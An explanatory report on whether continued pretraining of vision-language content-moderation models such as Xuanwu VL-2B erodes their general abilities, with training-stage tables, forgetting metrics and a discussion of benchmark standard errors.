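# Does domain-specific continued pretraining of a multimodal model erode its general capabilities?

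## What is continued pretraining of a vision-language model, and what might it cost?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model joined to an image encoder, so that it can respond in text to both images and text. In continued pretraining, developers take a model that has had general training and train it further on a large new corpus, often from a single field, before the later stages that teach it to follow instructions. Companies that moderate online content do this to teach a general model their rules and the tricks people use to get round them. Two of them have published detailed scores. *Xuanwu* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes Xuanwu VL-2B, a small model from the Chinese social-media company Hello Group, and *Yuvion VL* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of larger models from Alibaba. The worry in both cases is that a model that gets better at spotting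 disguised advertisements may get worse at arithmetic, writing code or recalling facts.

### The parts of the model and the loss

Nearly all current VLMs have the same three parts. The image encoder cuts a picture into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. The connector, a very small network, converts those lists into the form the language model uses for words. The language model reads the converted patches and the question as one sequence and writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

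In Xuanwu VL-2B, the encoder has about 304 million parameters, the connector about 4 million and the language model about 1.7 billion, so the language model has more than four fifths of the weights. A tile of 448 by 448 pixels becomes 256 tokens. The system cuts a large picture into up to twelve tiles and adds a thumbnail of the whole, so one picture can take up 3,328 tokens. The extra tokens are useful here because the offending text may be only a few pixels high and in a corner of the picture.

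The training signal is the next-token loss. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Beyond Static Models*, write it for a text of T tokens as

L = −(1/T) · Σ log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

where P is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave that token a probability of one half, the token adds about 0.69 to the sum; at one in a hundred it adds about 4.6. Training nudges the weights so that the loss falls. In a VLM the image tokens stand among the earlier tokens, so they inform the prediction, but they are not themselves targets: Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *InternVL3.5*, the report on a widely used open family of VLMs, compute the loss on text tokens only, and in conversations only on the reply.

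The formula has no term for anything outside the current training data. The model therefore keeps an earlier ability to the extent that training on the new data requires it, or that the weights that support it happen to change little.

### The order of training

Training starts with language pretraining on text alone. Books, websites and papers give the model grammar and general knowledge, but at this stage it can do little more than continue a text. Developers then train it to connect vision with language, first on pairs of images and captions and later on richer mixtures. Any continued pretraining on domain data comes next, followed by post-training. Post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers to instructions. Many recipes then add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt, a scoring rule gives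 each a reward, and training makes the better answers more likely. Wang and colleagues use a version that compares each answer with its group, by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation.

At each stage, the developers may freeze some parts of the model, so that training does not change their weights. The table lists these choices for the two moderation models. Yuvion VL starts from Qwen3-VL, and the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes that model's first training stages.

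| Stage | Parts that change in Xuanwu VL-2B | Parts that change in Qwen3-VL, then Yuvion VL |
|---|---|---|
| Joining vision to language, first step | connector | connector |
| Joining vision to language, second step | all | all |
| Continued pretraining on domain data | all | connector and language model |
| Supervised fine-tuning | all | all |
| Reinforcement learning | all | all (reasoning version only) |

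Freezing the vision encoder preserves its general visual abilities, which is the reason Qiu and colleagues give for freezing it. But this does not protect the language model, which presumably holds most of the factual knowledge and the reasoning and coding ability.

Wang and colleagues instead skip the connector-only step and train everything together from the start. In *UNIVID*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues at ByteDance (2026) keep the image encoder frozen throughout. They also start from a model trained only on text, so their video-moderation model learned to process visual input and to moderate it at the same time, and had no earlier VLM abilities to lose.

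Continued pretraining overlaps with supervised fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues use the same loss for both, and the two stages differ in their data and in when they occur in training. The data used for continued pretraining also varies between projects. Qiu and colleagues use captions, some general and some about risky symbols, people and objects. Zhang and colleagues, who call the stage mid-training, mix labelled moderation examples with instruction-following data and a sample of the original pretraining corpus. A finding about continued pretraining from one of these two projects may therefore not apply to the other.

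### Why a platform trains its own model

Moderation rules are long and differ from place to place. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted 3,014 words in the policy of the social network Bluesky, 9,412 in X's, 10,643 in TikTok's and 26,298 in Meta's. Local law and custom complicate the rules further. Qiu and colleagues mention hand gestures and flag variants that break the rules only in particular settings, and Zhang and colleagues add community slang.

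People who want to advertise something illegal disguise the text by putting it in tiny type on a product photograph, laying it over a picture as a faint watermark, or warping the letters. Zhang and colleagues argue that models trained mainly on natural photographs and public datasets often miss these details.

Cost may matter most. Yang and colleagues put the cost of running their seven-billion-parameter model at $180 per million videos, compared with $3,444 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and $4,830 for GPT-4.1. On the company's own benchmark, the model's descriptions covered 54.3 per cent of the violating events, compared with 55.1 per cent for Gemini and 36.1 per cent for GPT-4.1.

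The argument from rules is weaker now, however, because a platform can put its rules in the prompt. Majumdar and colleagues tested this on 4,000 Bluesky posts. They scored models by F1, which combines the share of violating posts that a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct. On a random sample of posts, Gemini 3.5 scored 0.60, the open model Gemma 4 scored 0.52, and Bluesky's deployed system scored 0.22. Llama Guard, a specialised safety model, scored 0.14, while the general model it is based on scored 0.44, and adding the full text of the policy did not close the gap. These figures rest on fewer than thirty violating posts, so the exact values are not very reliable, but the difference between 0.60 and 0.22 is large.

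Prompting does not solve the problem of cost. Gemini cost between $26 and $49 for the 4,000 posts, depending on how much of the policy the prompt included, or roughly $6,500 to $12,000 per million posts. A platform with a very large volume of posts may therefore still find it attractive to run its own small model, and a small model probably needs the extra training more than a large one does.

### Forgetting

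Forgetting is the loss, after further training, of performance that a model had before. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network seventeen single-digit sums involving a one, and then seventeen involving a two. After a single round of training on the twos, the network could no longer answer the ones properly. In a second experiment, a network learned two lists of paired items when trained on them together, but lost the first list when trained on them one after the other. Researchers have called this effect catastrophic interference or catastrophic forgetting ever since. The most common remedy, replay, resembles the joint training in the second experiment because it mixes old data, or a substitute for them, into the new.

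For language models, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, define forgetting item by item. They put the same N questions to the model before and after a training stage and count two kinds of change:

- forgetting, F = (questions right before and wrong after) / N
- backward transfer, BT = (questions wrong before and right after) / N

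The change in a benchmark score is BT minus F, so the score alone can hide forgetting. Suppose a model starts failing 120 of 1,000 questions that it used to pass, and starts passing 100 that it used to fail. Its score falls by only two percentage points, although it has forgotten the answers to 12 per cent of the test. Harmon and colleagues object to averaging because pieces of knowledge are not interchangeable; for example, remembering one American president does not make up for forgetting another.

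The item-level count also has weaknesses. Guessing produces both apparent losses and apparent gains. If two models guessed at random on two-option questions, the first would be right and the second wrong about 25 per cent of the time, which would count as forgetting even though no knowledge was lost. Harmon and colleagues subtract an estimate of this effect. A wrong answer also does not necessarily mean that the model has lost the knowledge. They found that a model with extra training on code could answer a question about presidents and then continue into program code, which made the answer hard to extract. The difference may not matter to a user who needs the answer, but it matters to the developer, because a lost habit of answering should be much easier to restore than a lost fact.

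### Two meanings of "safety"

Reports on moderation models use "safety" to mean both the ability to recognise harmful content in a post, image or conversation and the ability to refuse harmful requests from users. A moderation model needs to recognise harmful content, while a public chatbot needs to refuse harmful requests and probably needs some ability to recognise harmful content to do so.

Safeguards can conflict with a model's ability to report violent images. Yang and colleagues attribute part of GPT-4.1's poor performance to refusals, because its safeguards blocked the description and left an empty caption in 12.9 per cent of cases. Qiu and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.6 out of one of their comparisons because its guardrails interfered with the test.

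The same benchmark can be used to test either ability, in which case readers learn very little from its name. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built *MM-SafetyBench* to test refusal. It has 5,040 text-image pairs across thirteen scenarios, including fraud, hate speech and unqualified medical advice. The main score is the attack success rate, the share of requests that the model engages with, so lower is better. Some models looked safe only because they were incompetent, so Liu and colleagues added a separate refusal rate. IDEFICS, an early open VLM, avoided harmful replies largely by producing irrelevant ones.

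Qiu and colleagues use the same material to test recognition. Their model labels each request safe or unsafe, and the score is the detection rate, where higher is better. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026), a report on a compact moderation model, also scores recognition on MM-SafetyBench, with an F1 for the unsafe class. Neither score measures whether the model would comply if a user made the request in earnest. The detection rate also doesn't measure false alarms. The benchmark consists of requests that a model should decline or handle with a warning, so a classifier that labelled everything "unsafe" would score 100 per cent. Moderation recall, the share of violating items that a model flags, has the same limitation.

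### What the general suite tests

Developers check whether domain training has damaged other capabilities by running a general suite, a set of public benchmarks from outside the domain. These fourteen appear most often in the rest of this report.

| Benchmark | What it tests |
|---|---|
| MMLU | knowledge: multiple-choice questions in English on 57 school, university and professional subjects |
| C-Eval | knowledge: the same kind of examination in Chinese |
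| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry |
| BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) | reasoning in several steps, for example logic puzzles |
| GSM8K | school arithmetic in the form of word problems |
| MATH | competition mathematics |
| HumanEval | writing a Python function from its description, with automatic tests of the result |
| MBPP | writing short, basic Python programs, again with automatic tests |
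| IFEval | obeying instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit |
| MMMU | university-level questions that need both text and a figure, chart or photograph |
| MMStar | general image understanding, with questions that are hard to answer without the image |
| MathVista | mathematics in diagrams, plots and other pictures |
| OCRBench | reading text in images |
| HallusionBench | reporting what an image shows, even where an illusion or prior knowledge suggests something else |

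Zhang and colleagues average the first nine into one text score. For their multimodal score, they average the other five with AI2D, a test on textbook diagrams, and MMBench, a broad test of image understanding. These averages are convenient, but they can hide losses on individual tests. A gain on IFEval, which tests instruction following, can offset a loss of knowledge on C-Eval. The two-billion-parameter models that Zhang and colleagues compare also have little room to decline on GPQA Diamond, because they get about a third of the questions right and guessing among four options would get a quarter.

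### Comparing checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. In a stage-wise comparison, developers score the checkpoints from successive stages on the same benchmarks to find the stage at which each ability rose or fell. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints cannot show this. If a model loses five points in one stage and regains four in the next, the developer sees only a one-point loss.

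Zhang and colleagues publish a comparison of this kind to show how the profile of abilities changes across training stages, and they do not offer it as a fair baseline under equal training conditions. The data change from one stage to the next, and usually the learning rate and sometimes the set of frozen parts change too, so a drop between two checkpoints shows when the damage occurred but not what caused it. Early checkpoints have also had little or no instruction tuning, and may fail a question only because they answer in the wrong form. Harmon and colleagues give such models a few worked examples in the prompt, purely to teach them the format. Without a step like that, some of what looks like an ability gained in a later stage may only be the habit of answering in the expected way.

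## What happened to Xuanwu VL-2B at each training stage?

Xuanwu VL-2B's average score on text tests rose by 4.18 percentage points during mid-training, the stage that introduces most of the moderation data. This is the only stage where the published scores compare the same model before and after training on such data. However, most of the rise comes from a single test. The large text losses elsewhere in the published table come from a comparison with another team's model.

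### The recipe

Zhang and colleagues built Xuanwu VL-2B from an existing image encoder, InternViT-300M, and an existing language model, Qwen3 1.7B, rather than from a finished VLM. They joined the two with a new two-layer connector and trained the combined model in five steps. The learning rate in the table controls how far each update moves the weights.

| Step | Parts trained | Samples | Learning rate | Data |
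|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, alignment | connector | 1.3 million | 0.001 | image captions |
| Pre-training, general knowledge | all | 17.33 million | 0.001 | general image-text data and text |
| Mid-training | all | 2.8 million | 0.00002 | replay, instruction following, moderation, disguised spam |
| Supervised fine-tuning | all | 8.41 million | 0.00001 | 95% general, 5% moderation and spam |
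| Reinforcement learning | all | 0.81 million | 0.000001 | disguised spam only |

The whole pipeline took about 3,500 GPU-hours on 64 A100s, or a little over two days. At the reported speed of 6,100 tokens per second per GPU, that is about 77 billion tokens. Wang and colleagues used about 250 billion tokens for InternVL3.5's pre-training alone.

Mid-training is Xuanwu VL-2B's continued pretraining stage. About 1.75 million of its samples are replayed from the pre-training corpus. Another 148,000 teach instruction following, 646,000 teach moderation, and 257,000 teach the model to recognise disguised spam. Zhang and colleagues describe the replay as 10 per cent of the pre-training corpus, but that corpus is so large that replay makes up about 62 per cent of the mid-training mix. The two kinds of domain data, moderation and spam, make up only 32 per cent. The model may have seen the domain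 data more often than these counts imply, because the developers raised the sampling weights of their best business data by an undisclosed amount.

However, the replay offers only limited protection. It comes from Xuanwu's own pre-training corpus, where about 27 per cent of the raw samples are pure text, mostly mathematics problems, general instructions and Python code. This text cannot replace the 36 trillion tokens on which the Qwen Team had trained the language model.

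In reinforcement learning, the reward is an equally weighted sum of three parts: one for the right spam label, one for the required answer layout, and one for reading the hidden text. The reading reward is

R = 1 − (characters invented + characters missed) / max(characters written, characters in the true text)

If the hidden text has ten characters and the model writes twelve, nine of them correct, it has invented three and missed one, so the reward is 1 − 4/12, or about 0.67. Character order does not affect the reward. The reward does not measure any ability outside spam detection.

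### The published scores

Zhang and colleagues report four averages. Two cover the general suite, one over seven multimodal tests and one over nine text tests. The third, the moderation score, is the average recall across seven categories, such as advertising or pornography. It is based on 5,881 samples that people had reviewed by hand, and the model answers yes or no to whether a sample belongs to a given category. The fourth, adversarial OCR, is the share of rule-breaking characters that the model reads correctly in 2,504 images with disguised text.

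| Average score (%) | InternVL 3.5 2B, pre-trained | Xuanwu, pre-trained | Xuanwu after mid-training | Final Xuanwu VL-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal, 7 tests | 58.17 | 62.29 | 62.63 | 67.90 |
| Text, 9 tests | 58.27 | 51.96 | 56.14 | 58.38 |
| Moderation recall | 30.04 | 57.11 | 94.44 | 94.38 |
| Adversarial OCR | 64.62 | 63.75 | 75.35 | 82.82 |

The InternVL checkpoint and Xuanwu have the same image encoder and language model, but different teams trained them on different data, and Xuanwu was not trained from the InternVL checkpoint. The 6.31-point gap on text in this table is therefore a difference between two models, not a loss that one model slowly regained.

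InternVL and Xuanwu might differ for several reasons, none of them related to moderation. Wang and colleagues pre-trained on about 116 million samples, six times as many as Zhang and colleagues, and included a large amount of pure text specifically to preserve the language model's abilities. The proportion of text was similar in the two corpora (29 per cent for InternVL, 27 per cent for Xuanwu's raw data), so the amount probably matters more than the mix. Xuanwu's learning rate may also have contributed. During pre-training, the developers updated the whole language model at fifty times the rate they later used for mid-training, which seems likely to have disturbed what it had already learned.

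### The missing starting point

Measuring any loss of text ability from Xuanwu's training requires scores for Qwen3 1.7B before an image encoder was attached. Zhang and colleagues do not include them, but the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) does. The next table compares its scores for the base version, the model before post-training, with the text scores from Zhang and colleagues. The report gives no separate base scores for IFEval, C-Eval or HumanEval.

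| Text test (%) | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | InternVL 3.5 2B, pre-trained | Xuanwu, pre-trained | Xuanwu after mid-training | Final Xuanwu VL-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | – | 60.31 | 46.69 | 70.50 | 76.35 |
| GPQA Diamond | 28.28 | 34.34 | 21.72 | 24.75 | 32.83 |
| GSM8K | 75.44 | 76.12 | 77.41 | 78.92 | 73.92 |
| MMLU | 62.63 | 66.77 | 57.10 | 63.59 | 62.94 |
| C-Eval | – | 66.81 | 60.43 | 60.57 | 62.18 |
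| BBH | 54.47 | 59.13 | 58.15 | 58.73 | 59.68 |
| MATH | 43.50 | 58.50 | 36.54 | 36.24 | 41.10 |
| HumanEval | – | 52.44 | 62.20 | 62.80 | 65.85 |
| MBPP | 55.40 | 50.00 | 47.40 | 49.20 | 50.60 |

After pre-training, Xuanwu scores lower than the other pre-trained VLM by 21.96 points on MATH, 13.62 on IFEval, 12.62 on GPQA Diamond and 9.67 on MMLU, but 9.76 points higher on HumanEval. Its GPQA Diamond score is below chance.

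On the six tests with a score in every column, the base model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, averages 53.3, the InternVL checkpoint 57.5 and the pre-trained Xuanwu 49.7. More than half of the gap between InternVL and Xuanwu therefore comes from InternVL scoring above the base model, and the rest from Xuanwu scoring below it. On MATH, InternVL is 15 points above the base model and Xuanwu is 7 below. Xuanwu's average rises to 51.9 after mid-training and to 53.5 in the final model, about level with the base model.

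These figures are only roughly comparable. The Qwen Team put three to five worked examples in the prompt for each of these tests, whereas Zhang and colleagues say only that they followed the usual prompts and answer-extraction rules for each benchmark. Differences in prompting or answer extraction could easily produce a gap of three or four points. The GPQA scores do seem to refer to the same questions. The Qwen Team doesn't specify the Diamond subset for its base models, but 28.28 per cent corresponds to 56 of Diamond's 198 questions.

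There is a larger uncertainty. The Qwen Team released Qwen3 1.7B both as a base model and in a post-trained version, and Zhang and colleagues do not say which one they used. They praise its instruction following, which fits the post-trained version better. That version can answer directly or write out long reasoning first (its "thinking" mode), and the Qwen Team scored both:

| Test (%) | Qwen3 1.7B, direct answers | Qwen3 1.7B, thinking mode | Final Xuanwu VL-2B |
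|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 68.2 | 72.5 | 76.35 |
| C-Eval | 61.0 | 68.1 | 62.18 |
| GPQA Diamond | 28.6 | 40.1 | 32.83 |
| MATH (a 500-question subset for Qwen3) | 73.0 | 93.4 | 41.10 |

If Xuanwu began from this version, then pre-training alone lowered its IFEval score by about 21 points, and the complete pipeline greatly weakened its mathematics. The test conditions also differ here. The Qwen Team allowed answers of up to 32,768 tokens and sampled them with some randomness, while Zhang and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens and always took the most probable token. But these differences are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 30 points between direct answers and the final Xuanwu. Zhang and colleagues don't report whether the thinking mode survived, which may be the paper's most important omission for a buyer who wants a small general reasoner as well as a moderator.

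The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* does include the missing text-only scores. It lists each small VLM beside a text-only Qwen3 model, including Qwen3-VL-2B beside Qwen3-1.7B. Scores for the larger models suggest that adding vision need not weaken text performance much. The 30-billion-parameter VLM scores 70.4 on GPQA, the same as the newest text-only model of that size, and 88.4 on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, where the text-only model scores 89.3.

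### What changed during mid-training

Between pre-training and mid-training, the nine text scores rose by 37.66 points in total, and IFEval accounted for 23.81 of them. Zhang and colleagues added 148,000 instruction-following samples at this stage, some of them from IFEval-like Data. They state that the benchmark was not in the training data, and there is no reason to doubt it. Still, a gain on a test after training on very similar exercises is weak evidence of whether the model kept its other abilities.

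Without IFEval, the average gain on text is 1.73 points instead of 4.18. MMLU, which rose 6.49 points, accounts for almost half of that. The GPQA gain of 3.03 points amounts to six questions, and the HumanEval gain of 0.60 to a single problem. C-Eval and BBH rose by less than a point, and MATH fell by 0.30. For comparison, when Zhang and colleagues repeated the training with different image encoders, the text average after mid-training varied by 1.38 points. Mid-training seems to have left general text ability about where it was, with a probable recovery on MMLU.

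That recovery is somewhat odd, because the replay samples came from a corpus the model had already trained on and so probably didn't teach it new facts about law or chemistry. Perhaps the model had retained the facts through pre-training but had become worse at producing them in the expected form. The lower learning rate may also have helped it converge. The published scores are not enough to distinguish these possibilities.

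The multimodal average rose by only 0.34 points, entirely because of a 3.70-point gain on MathVista. The average score on the other six tests fell by 0.22 points. The largest fall was 0.89 points, on MMMU, which depends more on academic knowledge than most of the others.

The gains in the domain were very large compared with these small changes. Recall rose from 40.95 to 97.51 per cent for the high-risk category and from 29.53 to 98.36 for illegal content. The model also improved on seven of the eight kinds of disguised text, including handwriting (from 71.81 to 88.50) and warped letters (from 57.56 to 74.05). The exception was text fused into AI-generated pictures, where the score fell from 22.69 to 21.66.

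So a 2-billion-parameter model can take on more than 900,000 moderation and spam samples without an obvious further loss on this general suite. Training used 62 per cent replay data, a low learning rate and extra instruction data. Zhang and colleagues did not train a version without the replay or one without the moderation data, so it is unclear which of these three choices mattered. The domain data may have done some damage that the rest of the mix more than repaired.

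### Moderation data in the "general" stage

After pre-training, Xuanwu's moderation recall was already 57.11 per cent, compared with 30.04 for the InternVL checkpoint. For pornography, recall was 82.29 per cent, compared with 13.03. The stage that officially introduces moderation data had not yet begun, so the pre-trained Xuanwu may not have been a general model.

The model had certainly seen some relevant material in pre-training. Zhang and colleagues list Hateful Memes, a public dataset for detecting hate speech in captioned pictures, among the general question-answering data for that stage. But these memes are unlikely to teach a model to recognise pornography or advertising. Hello Group's own data would be a better explanation, though its use in pre-training is possible but unproven. Zhang and colleagues mention samples from the platform's daily feed and data from business reports, but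 they describe data preparation for pre-training and fine-tuning together, and their itemised list for pre-training appears to contain only public datasets. They also mention a filter that removes pornographic and other violating content, which would have reduced the model's exposure to such material.

General practice at answering questions about pictures may also explain the change. InternVL 3.5 2B went from 30.04 to 47.98 per cent after its own post-training, and its recall for pornography went from 13.03 to 61.80, although Wang and colleagues mention no moderation data in that training. Such practice presumably makes a model better at answering moderation questions, or at least readier to say yes to them. Zhang and colleagues publish no false-alarm rates for the seven categories, so it is impossible to tell which of these happened.

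One of the seven categories, "normal", has its own question, so a high score there does not rule out false alarms on the question about advertising. The final model's score of 99.95 per cent in this category is also hard to reconcile with the test set's 893 normal samples, since one mistake would give 99.89 per cent and none would give 100. The score must come from a different count or some kind of averaging that the paper does not describe.

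### The final model and its reported losses

Of the 8.41 million samples used for supervised fine-tuning, 8.01 million were general. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the multimodal average was 5.27 points higher than at the end of mid-training, and the text average was 2.24 points higher. GPQA rose by 8.08 points and MATH by 4.86. GSM8K fell by 5.00, even though the fine-tuning data included its official training questions.

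Average moderation recall hardly changed, but recall for illegal content fell from 98.36 to 92.19 per cent and recall for vulgar content rose from 72.31 to 79.08. The adversarial OCR score rose from 76.42 before reinforcement learning to 82.82 after it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no special training for the task, scored 76.72 on the same images. About three quarters of Xuanwu's lead comes from heavily watermarked images, where it scored 93.13 and Gemini scored 63.77. Gemini was slightly ahead on handwriting, long images and small text.

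Zhang and colleagues compare the final model with the finished InternVL 3.5 2B, and their model card labels the text comparison (58.38 for Xuanwu, 59.02 for InternVL) "text-only retention". That label is wrong because Xuanwu never had InternVL's abilities in the first place. The small gap also depends on IFEval, where Xuanwu leads by 6.47 points. It trails on seven of the other eight tests, and by an average of 1.52 points across all eight.

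The multimodal comparison has a different problem, because InternVL 3.5 2B's scores depend on who ran the tests. Zhang and colleagues measured it at 50.51 on MMMU and 60.30 on MathVista, whereas Wang and colleagues, who developed it, report 59.0 and 71.8. Averaging Wang and colleagues' figures for the same seven benchmarks gives 68.7, which would put InternVL slightly ahead of Xuanwu's 67.90 instead of 3.63 points behind. Developers tend to find the settings that suit their own model, and the two teams used different prompts, so neither average is clearly right. Xuanwu's lead therefore shouldn't count as evidence that domain training improved general vision.

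Zhang and colleagues say the largest text losses are on C-Eval, by 10.94 points, and BBH, by 3.17, but the C-Eval loss is relative to the older InternVL 3.0, which scored 73.12, while the BBH loss is relative to InternVL 3.5. Xuanwu's C-Eval loss is 1.48 points when compared with InternVL 3.5, and its BBH score is 7.79 points higher than InternVL 3.0's. Zhang and colleagues also list MBPP among the declines, although Xuanwu's 50.60 is higher than either InternVL model's score.

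InternVL 3.0 is a particularly poor baseline for this purpose because it contains a different language model, which began as a Qwen2.5 base model (*InternVL3*, 2025). Its high C-Eval score of 73.12 probably comes from its own later training or a difference in testing rather than from Qwen2.5, since the *Qwen3 Technical Report* lists a score of only 53.3 for the post-trained Qwen2.5 model of the corresponding size.

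One of the paper's two explanations for the losses is that the business data in mid-training "partially compresses general academic knowledge". If so, scores on the knowledge tests should have fallen during mid-training, but MMLU rose by 6.49 points, GPQA by 3.03 and C-Eval by 0.14. Xuanwu was already behind InternVL on all three before mid-training began. The scores might have risen further without the business data, but testing this would require a comparison run that nobody has published.

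The other explanation is that about 8 per cent of the model's outputs do not follow the required answer format, such as "ANSWER: A", so the scoring program cannot find the answer. This could be enough to explain the gap with InternVL 3.5. If the failures affect right and wrong answers equally, dividing each score by 0.92 would raise MMLU from 62.94 to 68.4, C-Eval from 62.18 to 67.6 and BBH from 59.68 to 64.9, all above InternVL 3.5. On C-Eval, the correction would still close only about half of the 10.94-point gap with InternVL 3.0. The calculation also assumes that the 8 per cent applies to each of these tests and that InternVL makes no such errors, and Zhang and colleagues give no figures for either. They could settle this fairly easily by rescoring both models' existing answers with a more lenient program.

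InternVL's own results are another reason not to blame moderation data too quickly. Zhang and colleagues found that InternVL 3.5 2B fell from 58.50 to 43.98 on MATH and from 66.81 to 63.66 on C-Eval between its pre-trained checkpoint and its finished version. Its post-training was general-purpose and meant to improve reasoning, so the 14.52-point drop on MATH looks more like a problem with how the model presents its answers, or how the test extracts them, than a loss of mathematical ability.

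The published scores are least complete for reinforcement learning, the only stage with no general data. Its reward includes a fixed answer layout, which could plausibly interfere with the formats other tests require. Zhang and colleagues report the effect of leaving this stage out only on disguised spam, where the score drops by 6.40 points and the false-positive rate rises from 0.08 to 0.12 per cent. They publish no general scores for the model just before reinforcement learning, so the five-point fall on GSM8K could have happened during either that stage or supervised fine-tuning.

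## Which differences between two checkpoints are real?

Most of the changes in Xuanwu VL-2B's general scores during mid-training are too small to distinguish from chance. The gains on MMLU and IFEval are the clear exceptions. The published scores and the number of questions in each test establish much of this, but some of it depends on item-by-item answers, which Zhang and colleagues' paper does not include.

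### Sampling error

A benchmark is a sample of the questions its designers could have asked, and another equally good sample would give a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, starts from this idea. Suppose a model has probability p of answering a randomly drawn question correctly. Its score on one question is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so the average is p and the variance is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Averaging over n independent questions divides the variance by n. The standard error is the square root of the result:

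SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

An observed score lies within 1.96 standard errors of the true score about 95 per cent of the time. HumanEval has 164 problems, so at a score of 62.20 per cent the standard error is 3.8 percentage points. Xuanwu's score rose from 62.20 to 62.80 per cent because it solved 103 problems instead of 102.

The simplest way to judge a difference is to treat the two scores as independent and add their variances, which gives a standard error of √(SE₁² + SE₂²). The table lists this standard error for the eight general tests whose size is easiest to establish. Every published score corresponds to a whole number of correct answers, except on MMLU, where the count is approximate.

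| Test | Questions | Change during mid-training (points) | Standard error of the change (points) | Change divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | about 14,000 | +6.49 | 0.58 | 11.1 |
| MATH | 5,000 | −0.30 | 0.96 | −0.3 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | +1.51 | 1.61 | 0.9 |
| MathVista | 1,000 | +3.70 | 2.22 | 1.7 |
| MMMU | 900 | −0.89 | 2.34 | −0.4 |
| MBPP | 500 | +1.80 | 3.16 | 0.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | +3.03 | 4.24 | 0.7 |
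| HumanEval | 164 | +0.60 | 5.35 | 0.1 |

Only MMLU passes the usual threshold of 1.96. The 23.81-point gain on IFEval, which has about 540 prompts, is roughly eight standard errors.

GPQA Diamond could not have detected a loss of scientific knowledge at this stage, because Xuanwu's scores before and after mid-training are both consistent with pure guessing. Xuanwu got 43 of the 198 questions right before mid-training and 49 after it, and guessing among four options would get about 49.5 right. Format errors could explain a score slightly below 25 per cent. Zhang and colleagues report a format error rate of 8 per cent, and a guesser with that share of unreadable answers would average 23 per cent.

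The pre-trained Xuanwu scored 9.76 points higher than InternVL on HumanEval, but this is only weak evidence that it was better at code, because the gap amounts to 16 problems, or 1.8 standard errors. The final model's five-point fall on GSM8K amounts to 66 questions, or 3.0 standard errors, which is stronger evidence of a change.

These calculations assume that questions are independent, which isn't true when several are about the same passage or picture. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that allowing for this grouping tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. AI2D and HallusionBench also have several questions about the same picture, so they probably need a similar correction.

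### Comparing answers question by question

Both checkpoints answer the same questions, and a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Subtracting one score from the other therefore cancels much of the luck in the choice of questions. A paired comparison takes advantage of this.

Give each question the value +1 if the model got it wrong before and right after, −1 if it got it right before and wrong after, and 0 if nothing changed. If BT and F are the shares of questions in the +1 and −1 groups, the average value is BT − F, which is the change in score. The average of the squared values is BT + F, because squaring removes the minus signs. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, so

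paired SE = √((F + BT − (BT − F)²) / n)

In the earlier example, the model loses 120 correct answers out of 1,000 and gains 100. Its score falls by 2 points with a standard error of 1.5, so the fall could easily be chance. A model that loses 30 and gains 10 also falls by 2 points, but its standard error is 0.63, so the fall is more than three standard errors. Dividing the net number of answers lost by the square root of the total number changed gives roughly the size of the fall in standard errors, which is 20/√220 = 1.3 for the first model and 20/√40 = 3.2 for the second.

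Without the individual answers, it is only possible to say what the paired result might be for Xuanwu:

- On HumanEval, the model may have gained one problem and lost none, or gained 21 and lost 20. Neither would be evidence of a change in coding ability.
- On GPQA Diamond, six gains and no losses would be about 2.4 standard errors, but ten gains and four losses would be only 1.6. If both checkpoints were guessing independently, more than 70 answers would have changed.
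- On MathVista, a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of answers would raise the ratio from 1.7 to 2.4, which would make the gain significant by the usual standard.
- On MMLU, the rise would be more than eight standard errors even if as many answers as possible had changed.

There is a useful shortcut for readers who have only the scores. Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the paired standard error is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. On HumanEval this is about 4 points near a score of 50 per cent, so a difference has to reach about 8 points to be significant at the 5 per cent level. With that standard error, a developer would miss a true loss of five points about three times out of four. A flat HumanEval score is therefore poor evidence that a model's coding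 ability survived. (How large a loss a developer should accept is a separate question, which belongs to the design of the comparison.)

The shortcut is probably too pessimistic for successive checkpoints of one model, which may agree on more questions than two unrelated models do. For more than two checkpoints, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a statistical model that estimates an effect for each checkpoint while accounting for correlation between related questions. It assumes this correlation is the same within every group of questions, and the paper recommends checking the result against Miller's formula, which does not need that assumption.

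### Variation in answers, training runs and prompts

A language model usually draws its answers at random from the probabilities it computes, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Sida Wang calls this variation "prediction noise" and uses "data noise" for the variation that comes from which questions are in the test. He found that prediction noise is typically larger than data noise when comparing models. Developers can reduce prediction noise by asking each question several times and averaging the results. On HumanEval, pairing and averaging together reduce the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

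The number of attempts worth making at each question depends on the test. In Miller's worked example, where the model's chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100%, making two attempts per question instead of one cuts the variance of the score by a third, four attempts cut it by half, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds.

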